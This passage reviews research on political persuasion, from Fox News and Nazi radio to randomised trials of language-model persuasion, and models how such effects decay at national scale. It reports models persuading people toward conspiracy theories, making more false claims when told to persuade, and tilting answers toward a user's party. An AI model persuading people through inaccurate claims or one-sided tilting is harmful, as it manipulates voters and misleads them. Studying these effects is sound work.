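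The effect was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. It should have shrunk if viewers had only needed time to notice the channel's slant and discount it. Fox was still broadcasting in 2004, so this is evidence that continued exposure can sustain an effect, but it doesn't show how long the effect would have lasted if the channel had closed.

Later estimates are larger. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used Fox News's channel number, since people watch more of a channel with a low number. They found that Republicans gained 0.3 points among viewers whom a lower number led to watch 2.5 more minutes a week. They estimate that Fox may have added about six points to the Republican vote by 2008. That is half a point a year over the 12 years since its launch, roughly the speed of generational replacement when the generations disagree sharply. The six-point estimate is less certain than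 the 0.3-point one because it depends on a model of how viewers' ideology develops over years. In *From viewers to voters*, Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) also find a lasting influence, with Fox moving Americans' ideology and party loyalty to the right between 2000 and 2020.

#### Russia and Germany

NTV's effect was more than ten times Fox's effect in the towns that received Fox. NTV reached about three-quarters of the population. The party it hurt, Unity, had existed for only about three months, so voters had little experience of it and no old loyalty to it. NTV was also the only national channel to criticise the government, whereas Fox joined several established networks. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox had less effect in towns with more cable channels.

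Adena and colleagues estimate that German radio reduced the Nazi vote before Hitler took over the stations and increased it afterwards. Radio had avoided politics until 1929, when the government began to broadcast news in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air. In the election of September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, compared with an estimated 22.3% without radio. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations, and five weeks later his party won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. This 2.9-point gain was about a quarter of the increase in the Nazi vote since the November 1932 election.

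The Nazis also used arrests and violence in that campaign. Comparing places with and without radio removes their nationwide effect, but not the effect of any heavier use of them where radio reached. Some of the 2.9 points may also have come from the end of anti-Nazi broadcasts, since the same listeners had previously heard only the government's side for more than three years.

Broadcasts could also backfire. In the following years, antisemitic propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but fewer in places without one. Adena and colleagues conclude that propaganda works when listeners are already inclined to believe it, and can have the opposite effect when they aren't.

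### Randomised trials of campaigns

In a randomised trial, researchers decide who gets the message, so they don't have to find a case where geography happened to decide it. The control group is exposed to the same news and opposing campaign, so the difference between the groups is the effect of the message alone.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field trials of methods such as canvassing, phone calls and post with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that campaign contact has zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Contact several months before the election sometimes changed voting intentions, but the change had disappeared by election day. Contact close to election day had no effect. Campaigns were more persuasive in primaries and in referendums on local and state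 measures, where voters couldn't simply follow the party label.

Some campaigns do win votes, even though the average effect is zero. Working America, a canvassing organisation allied to the trade unions, used early trials to find out which kinds of voter responded to its visits, then focused on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in a summary for campaigners that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. The gain depended on the early trials, which most campaigns don't run.

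Political advertisements have small effects, too. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, run weekly during the campaign. Compared with watching a car insurance advertisement, watching a political one moved ratings of the candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero. Effects were similarly small for attacks and praise, for Democrats and Republicans, and in the primaries and the general election.

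Participants in those experiments usually saw one or two advertisements, but a campaign can show the same one many times. According to The New Republic, research on television advertising from 2000 to 2018 found that the volume of advertising matters more than how moving any single advertisement is. The effects were larger in races below the presidential level, where voters know less about the candidates.

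#### How fast the effect of advertising fades

The best evidence on how quickly the effects of political advertising fade comes from Texas. In January 2006, as Governor Rick Perry prepared to run for re-election, his campaign let Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomize when his television advertisements started in 18 media markets and how many ran. The researchers surveyed voters by phone throughout. At the highest volume, a typical viewer would have seen the advertisements about ten times in a week. Perry's support rose by about five points in the week they ran, but almost all of that gain was gone a week later.

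The treatment effect was large, but its persistence after a week was close to zero. A poll taken during the advertising would have suggested that the campaign had worked, even though a poll ten days later would have shown no sign of it.

The experiment took place ten months before the election, when few voters were thinking about the governor. People who form a quick impression of a candidate from an advertisement may drop it just as quickly, while opinions on a moral issue they have argued about for years could behave differently. But Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) cite the result, along with later research, as evidence that the effects of political messages dissipate rapidly. In their own field trial, people saw online advertisements more than 1.1 million times. The effect on the Democratic vote share was small, and the trial was precise enough to rule out a large one.

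### Long conversations and a month of CNN

The effects of some forms of persuasion last longer. A widely reported 2014 paper claimed that talking with a gay canvasser for about 20 minutes raised support for same-sex marriage for months. The journal *Science* retracted the paper the next year, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague found signs that its main author had invented the data.

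Broockman and Kalla then tested the method themselves, on attitudes to transgender people. In Miami in 2015, 56 canvassers visited voters who had already filled in what looked like an unrelated survey. In the treatment group, the canvasser spent about ten minutes asking people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to think about transgender people with that experience in mind. Canvassers talked to the control group about recycling. Feelings towards transgender people became about ten points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and most of the difference remained three months later.

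The ten points are degrees of warmth, so they don't mean that 10% of people changed sides. But on the same scale, the average American's warmth toward gay people rose by less than ten points between 1998 and 2012. The conversations also raised support for a law against discrimination, even after people had seen opposing arguments.

Larger trials since then have found weaker effects. Kalla and Broockman tested similar conversations about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people on 6,869 voters in seven places. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations and lasted at least four months. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, that would be about four percentage points (0.08 × 50). Canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. Views changed when canvassers and voters also shared their own experiences without passing judgement, which takes time and training.

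In September 2020, the same two researchers paid some regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week, while a control group watched as usual. After a month, the paid viewers were about five points more likely to believe that people suffer from long COVID, and about seven points more likely to support voting by post. They had learned about stories that Fox had barely covered.

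When the payments stopped, most of the viewers went back to Fox, and two months later the effects had largely gone. The effects of the doorstep trials may have lasted longer because of what people heard afterwards. The Fox viewers went back to hearing the other side's arguments every day, while few voters in Miami were hearing daily arguments about transgender people in 2015.

### Why persuasion can leave the national total unchanged

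A trial measures the effect of one side's message while everything else stays the same, but outside a trial the other side is usually campaigning too. If supporters' advertisements win over 3% of the public and opponents' advertisements win over another 3%, the polls show no change even though both campaigns worked. Each side has reason to keep spending because it would lose ground if it stopped. Offsetting campaigns may explain why American opinion on abortion has stayed level.

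The broadcasting studies fit this account. The German government in 1930 and Hitler in 1933 had no opponents on the radio, and in Russia one channel broadcast criticism that the others left out. In these cases the effects were several points. Fox, by contrast, entered a market where other channels already competed for viewers, and its effect on a town was less than one point in its first four years.

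However, opposing messages cancelling each other out can't explain why Kalla and Broockman found zero effect. People the campaigns contacted and people they didn't contact heard the same opposing messages, so a real effect of contact would have appeared as a difference between the two groups. By the last weeks of a general election, most voters know each candidate's party and have heard the main arguments, so one more visit adds little.

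Campaigns and media also reach only some of the people they might persuade. In Miami, 1,825 people had completed the first survey and agreed to more, but only about 500 came to the door. In 2000, about 17% of Americans said they had watched Fox in the past week, and those viewers were already more Republican than other people. Trials avoid this problem by paying participants or counting only those who answer, so they measure the effect on people whom a campaign would first have to reach.

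Decay limits how much a campaign can gain by running longer. Suppose that advertising adds two points of support each week, and that half of the total gain disappears before the next week's advertising. The gain is two points after the first week, three after the second and 3.5 after the third, and it never exceeds four. A year-long campaign therefore gains barely more support than a month-long one, and support returns to where it started after the advertising stops.

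## Randomised trials of persuasion by AI

In trials, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI system moves people's stated opinion of a policy by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. Most of that movement then disappears. In the longest follow-up so far, about a seventh of the effect remained after five to ten months. The effects are smaller on subjects people already know well, such as American presidential candidates.

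These trials test large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to reply to whatever a person types. Most follow the same plan. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something harmless or has no conversation, and the researchers compare the two groups' average final ratings.

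Like the degrees of warmth in the Miami trial, these effects are points on a rating scale, not percentages of people. A group's average rises by ten points if everyone moves from 30 to 40, without anyone crossing the midpoint, or if everyone moves from 45 to 55, and so changes sides.

### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported an early result that drew wide attention. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's model GPT-4 then responded to that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

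Two later papers are by several of the same researchers, so neither is an independent replication. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to theories about events that are still unfolding. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against a theory, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when arguing for conspiracies, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for them.

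Whether conversations with AI lead people towards the truth therefore depends on what the model's operator tells it to argue and whether the model follows that instruction. The 2024 result doesn't mean that such conversations naturally have this effect.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political statements, on subjects from health care to immigration. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 scale points.

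Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. The journal version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved it by about three points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by about 10.5. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that messages written by models also changed Americans' attitudes to divisive policies, including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

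*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The interactive messages were meant to make people think harder about the issue. If conversation persuades mainly by letting the model present more facts, this result could be consistent with studies that found conversation helps. The American studies were also smaller, so they could have missed a gain of three points.

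#### Size and later training

Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model went with a gain of 1.59 scale points. The most advanced models of the time had an effect of about 10.6 points, so the trend predicts:

- with ten times the computation: 10.6 + 1.59 = 12.2 points
- with a hundred times the computation: 10.6 + 3.19 = 13.8 points

The trend was clear among models that the researchers had trained further in the same way. Among commercial models, whose makers train them further in different and undisclosed ways, the estimated gain per tenfold increase was only 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily be zero.

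This later training can matter more than size. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025 that outsiders believe are the same size. When the researchers compared them directly, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times the computation to gain that much from size alone.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Their most successful method used a second model to predict which of several replies would change the person's opinion most. It added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of openly available models, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to remain limited to a few large companies.

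#### Personalisation

Adapting arguments to each person, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added little to its effect in the British trials. Some models received information about the participant, including their starting opinion, their reasons for it and in some cases their age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

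Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had basic personal details about the person it was debating, but not clearly more persuasive without them. Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear gain from tailored messages.

Sample size may explain some of this disagreement. If people's final ratings typically differ by 15 points from what their starting opinions would predict, a comparison of two groups of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of 1.3 points, three times the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Smaller studies could easily miss the effect or overstate it. The British result is the most precise, but it covers what a model can do with a short questionnaire, and a model that has talked to someone for months would have much more information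 about them.

#### Facts, true and false

Models were most persuasive when they presented many facts. The researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen before arguing. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for only telling the model to be persuasive. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points.

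Kalla and Broockman found almost the opposite with canvassers, whose arguments failed without personal stories. But the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice, whereas the models' arguments were about policies, many of which people may have known little about. A model also has no experiences of its own to share, so it is poorly suited to the canvassers' method.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another model, and rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

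However, false claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims quickly probably runs out of solid ones and starts to include doubtful ones. In the 500 conversations from the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those conversations contained about 22 factual claims on average, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

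### Candidates in national elections

The effects were smaller in the 2024 American presidential election. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the vote. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations took about six minutes (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*).

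The health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the general effect at 2 to 3 points and note that about a third of it remained a month later.

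Lin and colleagues repeated the trial before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The effects there were larger, about ten points among voters who had opposed the candidate. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also moved opinion by ten points or more. Familiarity probably explains much of this difference, since Americans had been hearing about Trump for most of a decade, while few people in Massachusetts are likely to have held strong views on regulating psychedelics.

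As in the policy trials, the chatbots were most persuasive when they gave specific evidence. In all three countries and with every model tested, they were less accurate when they argued for right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

#### Comparison with advertising

The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of political advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The comparison is reasonable because both figures measure support for presidential candidates. Comparing the effect of a candidate's advertisement with a ten-point shift produced by AI on a little-known policy would exaggerate AI's advantage.

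The conversations also took much longer. A typical television advertisement lasts 30 seconds, so a six-minute conversation takes about 12 times as long for four times the effect, which makes the advertisement more effective per minute. The conversation's larger total effect depends on people being willing to give it six minutes of attention.

#### Feelings about the other party

Other recent trials measure how people feel about their political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), some participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican, to learn how Republicans think about environmental policy. The control group debated whether cats or dogs are better. The conversation about politics made people warmer towards the other party.

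*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an American experiment that varied a chatbot's party and its position on an issue independently, so people could talk to a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with them. The researchers questioned participants again after at least a month. Trials like these could matter for polarisation, but people who feel warmer towards their opponents don't necessarily change their views on policy.

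### AI against expert humans

Early comparisons found little difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the available studies and found an overall difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. Results varied with the model, the topic and whether people read a message or had a conversation.

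Newer models are clearly more persuasive than humans in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four trials with 6,923 people in Britain, run from October 2025 to May 2026. An earlier version appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In the first three trials, participants talked for about 14 minutes about one of ten British policies with a human or with one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group had a non-political chat with GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

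| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with feedback and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
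| AI models | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

In most groups of human persuaders, the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues they expected to argue best. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two trials was reliably more persuasive than the models.

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. As repeated interviews show, some of these people would have changed their answer anyway, but this should affect both groups equally. The difference of about 16 percentage points is therefore good evidence that the models persuaded more opponents than the humans did.

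#### Speed and quantity

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points, to almost exactly that of the coached debaters.

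The limited models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Making 25 fewer claims reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. That is about half the 0.30 points per claim in the earlier British trials, where conversations usually contained far fewer claims. Each extra claim probably adds less than the one before, so models may not become much more persuasive by writing even longer replies.

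This may also explain why earlier studies found no difference, since a model's speed gives it no advantage in a comparison of written messages of similar length. But the limits also made the model reply more slowly and write shorter messages. Either change could affect persuasion in other ways, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

The trials used text chat, which favoured the models. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, where they can use their voice and expression, but here they had to type to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text. The results show that models can outperform skilled humans in a text chat, but not that a model would do better than a canvasser at someone's door or a friend whose judgement the person trusts.

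### Donations and petitions

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so researchers have also tested whether AI can persuade them to give money or sign petitions. In the fourth trial against expert humans, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Each had a conversation of about ten minutes. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, some talked with one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group discussed a non-political topic. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

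The model was about three times as effective as the canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. But the ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the top of that range, the model would have been less than twice as effective. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 14.7 pence with a margin of error of 3.4 pence.

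Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign petitions, in a sample of 14,779 British adults. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Signing took more commitment than answering a survey question, because people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

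The models that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second. The studies had only 15 and 8 conditions, so the true correlation could still be moderate. But instructions to use facts, which changed opinions the most in earlier trials, produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight approaches tested.

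Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI campaign could therefore produce many more signatures without changing public opinion much. A politician who judged public opinion by the number of petitions and emails could then mistake greater activity among existing supporters for a shift in opinion.

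### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the trials that compared AI with expert humans. Of the 4,055 people in the three trials on policy, 2,782 took part, usually about ten months after their conversation. The table compares the results with those from earlier follow-ups.

| Conversation | Effect at first | Time since | Share remaining |
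|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on conspiracy theories | 20% fall in belief | 2 months | Nearly all |
| GPT-4o on British policies | About 9 points | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbots on American candidates | 2 to 3 points | 1 month | About a third |
| Newer models on British policies | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Humans on British policies | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 5%, possibly none |
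| AI or canvassers on donations | 21.3 and 6.6 pence | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The models' remaining effect on policy opinions was 1.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The humans' remaining effect was 0.4 points and could have been zero. A larger share of the models' initial effect remained, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that persuasion by AI lasts longer than persuasion by people.

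The effect appears to fade more slowly over time. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, as happened in the first month of the GPT-4o trial, only about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 14% that remained suggests that most of the effect fades quickly while a small part lasts. This comparison is rough, because the two trials used different models and issues.

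The lasting effect of the AI conversations, 1.9 points, is similar to what some human campaigns have achieved. If people's ratings of a policy have a standard deviation of about 25 points, this is 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the lasting effect of Kalla and Broockman's doorstep conversations. The immediate effect of the AI conversations was about six times as large, so a survey taken straight afterwards would greatly exaggerate the advantage of AI over canvassing.

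Conspiracy beliefs are the exception, perhaps because people who learn a fact that undermines a conspiracy theory keep finding that fact convincing, whereas on most political issues they go on hearing reasonable arguments for the other side. Another difference is that whether a conspiracy happened is a matter of fact, while support for a policy depends partly on values.

### Politeness and paid attention

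Some of the immediate effect may come from participants moving their ratings to be agreeable, rather than from a change of opinion. People who have just spent ten minutes hearing the case for a policy can guess what the researchers hope to see. In the American election trial, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

Politeness would also make persuasion seem to fade faster than it does. If 4 of the 12.9 points in the policy trials were politeness and had gone by the follow-up, the real effect would have been 8.9 points at first, and the remaining 1.9 points would be 21% of it rather than 14%. But politeness can't easily explain effects that last for months, or why people gave away part of their own bonus. It also can't easily explain why the models were more persuasive than humans, unless people were more polite to the models.

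Paying participants is a bigger problem, because in everyday life people can ignore a political message or close the window. Participants in the British trials could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet in the 2025 trials they stayed for seven on average. Many therefore found the conversations interesting enough to continue. But they had already signed up for paid surveys, and people who would never do so may react differently.

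The choice of issues probably makes the effects larger, too. In the first of the 2025 studies, the researchers initially picked policies with moderate support, which left room for opinion to move. In the trials against expert humans, the debaters chose issues on which they expected to be persuasive, and everyone else argued about the same ones. Neither set represents issues on which people have heard both sides for decades. The presidential trial is a better guide to those, and its effects were less than half the average in the British policy trials.

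### Warnings and repeated contact

People may also become more guarded as they learn what AI systems can be used for. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before a model tried to change their views, and in one study others were also told the model's specific motives. The warning gave some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as written by AI did not make it less persuasive. People seem to care more about the persuader's motives than about whether it is a machine.

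People may also come to trust an AI persuader less with experience. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to influence people's answers to ten quiz questions. People chose the answer the model recommended 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. But the model became less persuasive during the quiz, while the humans did not. The persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so participants had good reason to stop trusting them. A model that was usually right might keep people's trust for longer.

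None of the main trials on policies or candidates tested repeated conversations about the same issue over several months. In the British trials that compared AI with experts, participants could return for several sessions, but each session within a trial covered a different policy. Repeated conversations could renew the effect before it faded, or people could get bored and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues call for trials to test this.

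Participants in those trials also did not hear models argue both sides of the same issue. The closest test is the trial on conspiracy theories, in which a model argued for the theories and a later correction reversed its effect. Models on opposite sides of an ordinary political issue might also cancel each other out, as rival campaigns can.

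## From trial effects to population rates

A trial measures how much a conversation changes the opinions of the people who have it, but a national poll also includes people who didn't. To turn trial results into national rates, we need to know how many people a message reaches and how much of its effect lasts. Based on the effect that remained at the longest follow-up so far, AI would have to talk to about one adult in eight each year to move opinion as fast as the median GSS attitude changes, and to nearly every adult each year to match the rise in support for same-sex marriage.

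### Reach, effect and persistence

The simplest conversion is:

annual net change = reach × treatment effect × persistence − opposing persuasion

Suppose an AI campaign talks to 12% of adults in a year and shifts their opinions by an average of five points, and 40% of that effect remains at the end of the year. With no opposition, national opinion moves by 0.12 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.24 points, which is the median yearly change for GSS attitudes. To match the change in opinion on same-sex marriage, which was 1.76 points a year, the campaign would have to talk to 1.76/(5 × 0.40) = 88% of adults.

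If the opposing side reaches 10% of adults with an equally persuasive system, it offsets 0.20 points, leaving a net change of 0.04 points a year. At that rate, a ten-point shift would take 250 years.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) start from Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and object that almost all research on AI persuasion has skipped the first. In one of their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants living in the United States illegally should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge state residents. Support was about 13 percentage points higher right after the conversation and about 5 points higher five weeks later.

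The table applies the formula to measured effects, again with no opposition.

| Conversation | Points left per person reached | Time since | Reach needed for 0.24 points a year | Reach needed for 1.76 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British policies, average model in 2025 | 3.7 | 1 month | 6.5% | 48% |
| British policies, most persuasive set-up in 2025 | 6.2 | 1 month | 4% | 28% |
| College fees for immigrants | 5 | 5 weeks | 5% | 35% |
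| American presidential candidates | 0.8 | 1 month | 30% | More than everyone |
| British policies, newer models | 1.9 | 5 to 10 months | 13% | 93% |

The top two rows show the immediate effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured (9.4 and 15.9 points) multiplied by 39%, the middle of their range for the share that remained after a month. They measured persistence only for GPT-4o, so the second row assumes that the effect of the most persuasive set-up fades at the same rate.

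The last row is the best guide to an annual rate, because the others are calculated as if the effect remaining after about a month lasted all year. But it is imprecise, and the reach needed to match the median attitude could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 60%.

In these figures, one point on a 0–100 rating scale stands for one percentage point of the population, except in the trial on college fees, which counted supporters. If ratings followed a bell curve around the midpoint with a standard deviation of 25, a one-point shift would move about 1.6% of people across the midpoint. If most people had strong views and gave ratings near the ends of the scale, fewer would cross it.

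### Why repeated contact levels off

A long AI campaign would level off for the same reason as long advertising. Month by month, the accumulated effect is:

effect this month = last month's effect × (1 − share that fades) + new effect

It stops growing when each month's loss equals each month's gain, which happens at:

ceiling = monthly gain ÷ share that fades each month

Suppose a campaign moves 5% of adults by ten points each month, which shifts national opinion by 0.5 points. If 20% of the accumulated shift fades every month, it levels off at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 points. The table compares this campaign with two steady trends.

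| Total change (points) after | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign with decay | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Same-sex marriage (1.76 a year) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| Median attitude (0.24 a year) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

In its first year, the campaign moves opinion faster than support for same-sex marriage rose on average. It gains almost nothing after the second year, so extrapolating the first year's rate to 23 points over a decade would overstate its effect. By the tenth year, even the median attitude has changed nearly as much as the campaign has moved opinion. If the campaign stops, half of its effect disappears in about three months and 93% within a year.

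Long trends escape this ceiling because nobody has to keep renewing the effects of generational replacement, or of learning that a relative is gay.

#### What would break the ceiling

The ceiling assumes that the whole effect fades at the same rate, but the follow-ups suggest that a small part lasts. Suppose that 14% of each month's gain, the share left in the longest follow-up, never fades. The campaign then adds 0.07 permanent points a month, or 0.84 a year, and the rest of its effect levels off at 0.43/0.2 = 2.15 points. After ten years the total is about 10.5 points instead of 2.5.

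Over a decade, it therefore matters more whether that small remainder is permanent than how large the immediate effect is. No trial of AI persuasion on policy has followed people long enough to find out. The calculation also assumes that a person's tenth conversation has as much effect as the first, though by then they may have heard all the arguments.

Repetition could instead make each conversation more persuasive. Chen and colleagues think that chatbots will very likely persuade more as users grow to trust them and feel attached to them. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, also expect ongoing relationships with humanlike AI systems to increase their persuasive power. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is thin and mixed, since the model in Liu and colleagues' quiz lost influence as people got used to it. A one-off increase in persuasiveness would also only raise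 the level at which the total effect stops growing. If the monthly gain doubled to one point, the total would level off at five points. The total would keep growing only if the effects of each conversation kept getting larger, or if trust stopped them from fading.

Opinion could also spread between people. If those already persuaded won over enough others each month to add 10% to the accumulated effect, they would replace half of what fades, and the ceiling would rise to 0.5/(0.2 − 0.1) = 5 points. At 20% they would replace all of it, and opinion would climb by six points a year. Above 20% the change would speed up until few people were left to convert. The AI trials couldn't detect such spread, because they questioned only the individuals recruited online. Opponents talk to their friends too, so spread would help whichever side's view passed more easily from person to person.

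### How many people chatbots reach

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Only 8% of adults had asked chatbots about that year's elections, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). About 40% of those, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

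A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship found much wider use, with two in five Americans saying they had used AI tools to search for election information, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The wording may explain much of the gap, because "AI tools" could include the summaries search engines now put above their results, and many people who read those would not say they had asked a chatbot. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026) reports that after the vote on 3 November, only 1% of Americans named chatbots as their main source for the results.

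With these shares, the formula gives an upper limit on how far chatbots could have moved national opinion. If everyone in Pew's 8% had a conversation as persuasive as those in the British trials, and every chatbot argued for the same side, national opinion would move by 0.08 × 1.9 = 0.15 points. It would move by 0.76 points if the true reach was 40%, and by less than one point a year even if the reach was half of all adults.

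#### What chatbots tell voters

Ordinary chatbots don't all argue for the same side. To test this, Princeton researchers had ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races send election questions from their own accounts. Before the vote, ChatGPT named a best-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. About a week after the vote, when nobody could act on the advice, it did so in 34 of 616, according to CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026).

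ChatGPT's memory of a user also tilted its answers slightly towards that user's party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation before the vote. Such a tilt has little effect on the national total because it nudges Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, but it could push the two parties' supporters apart.

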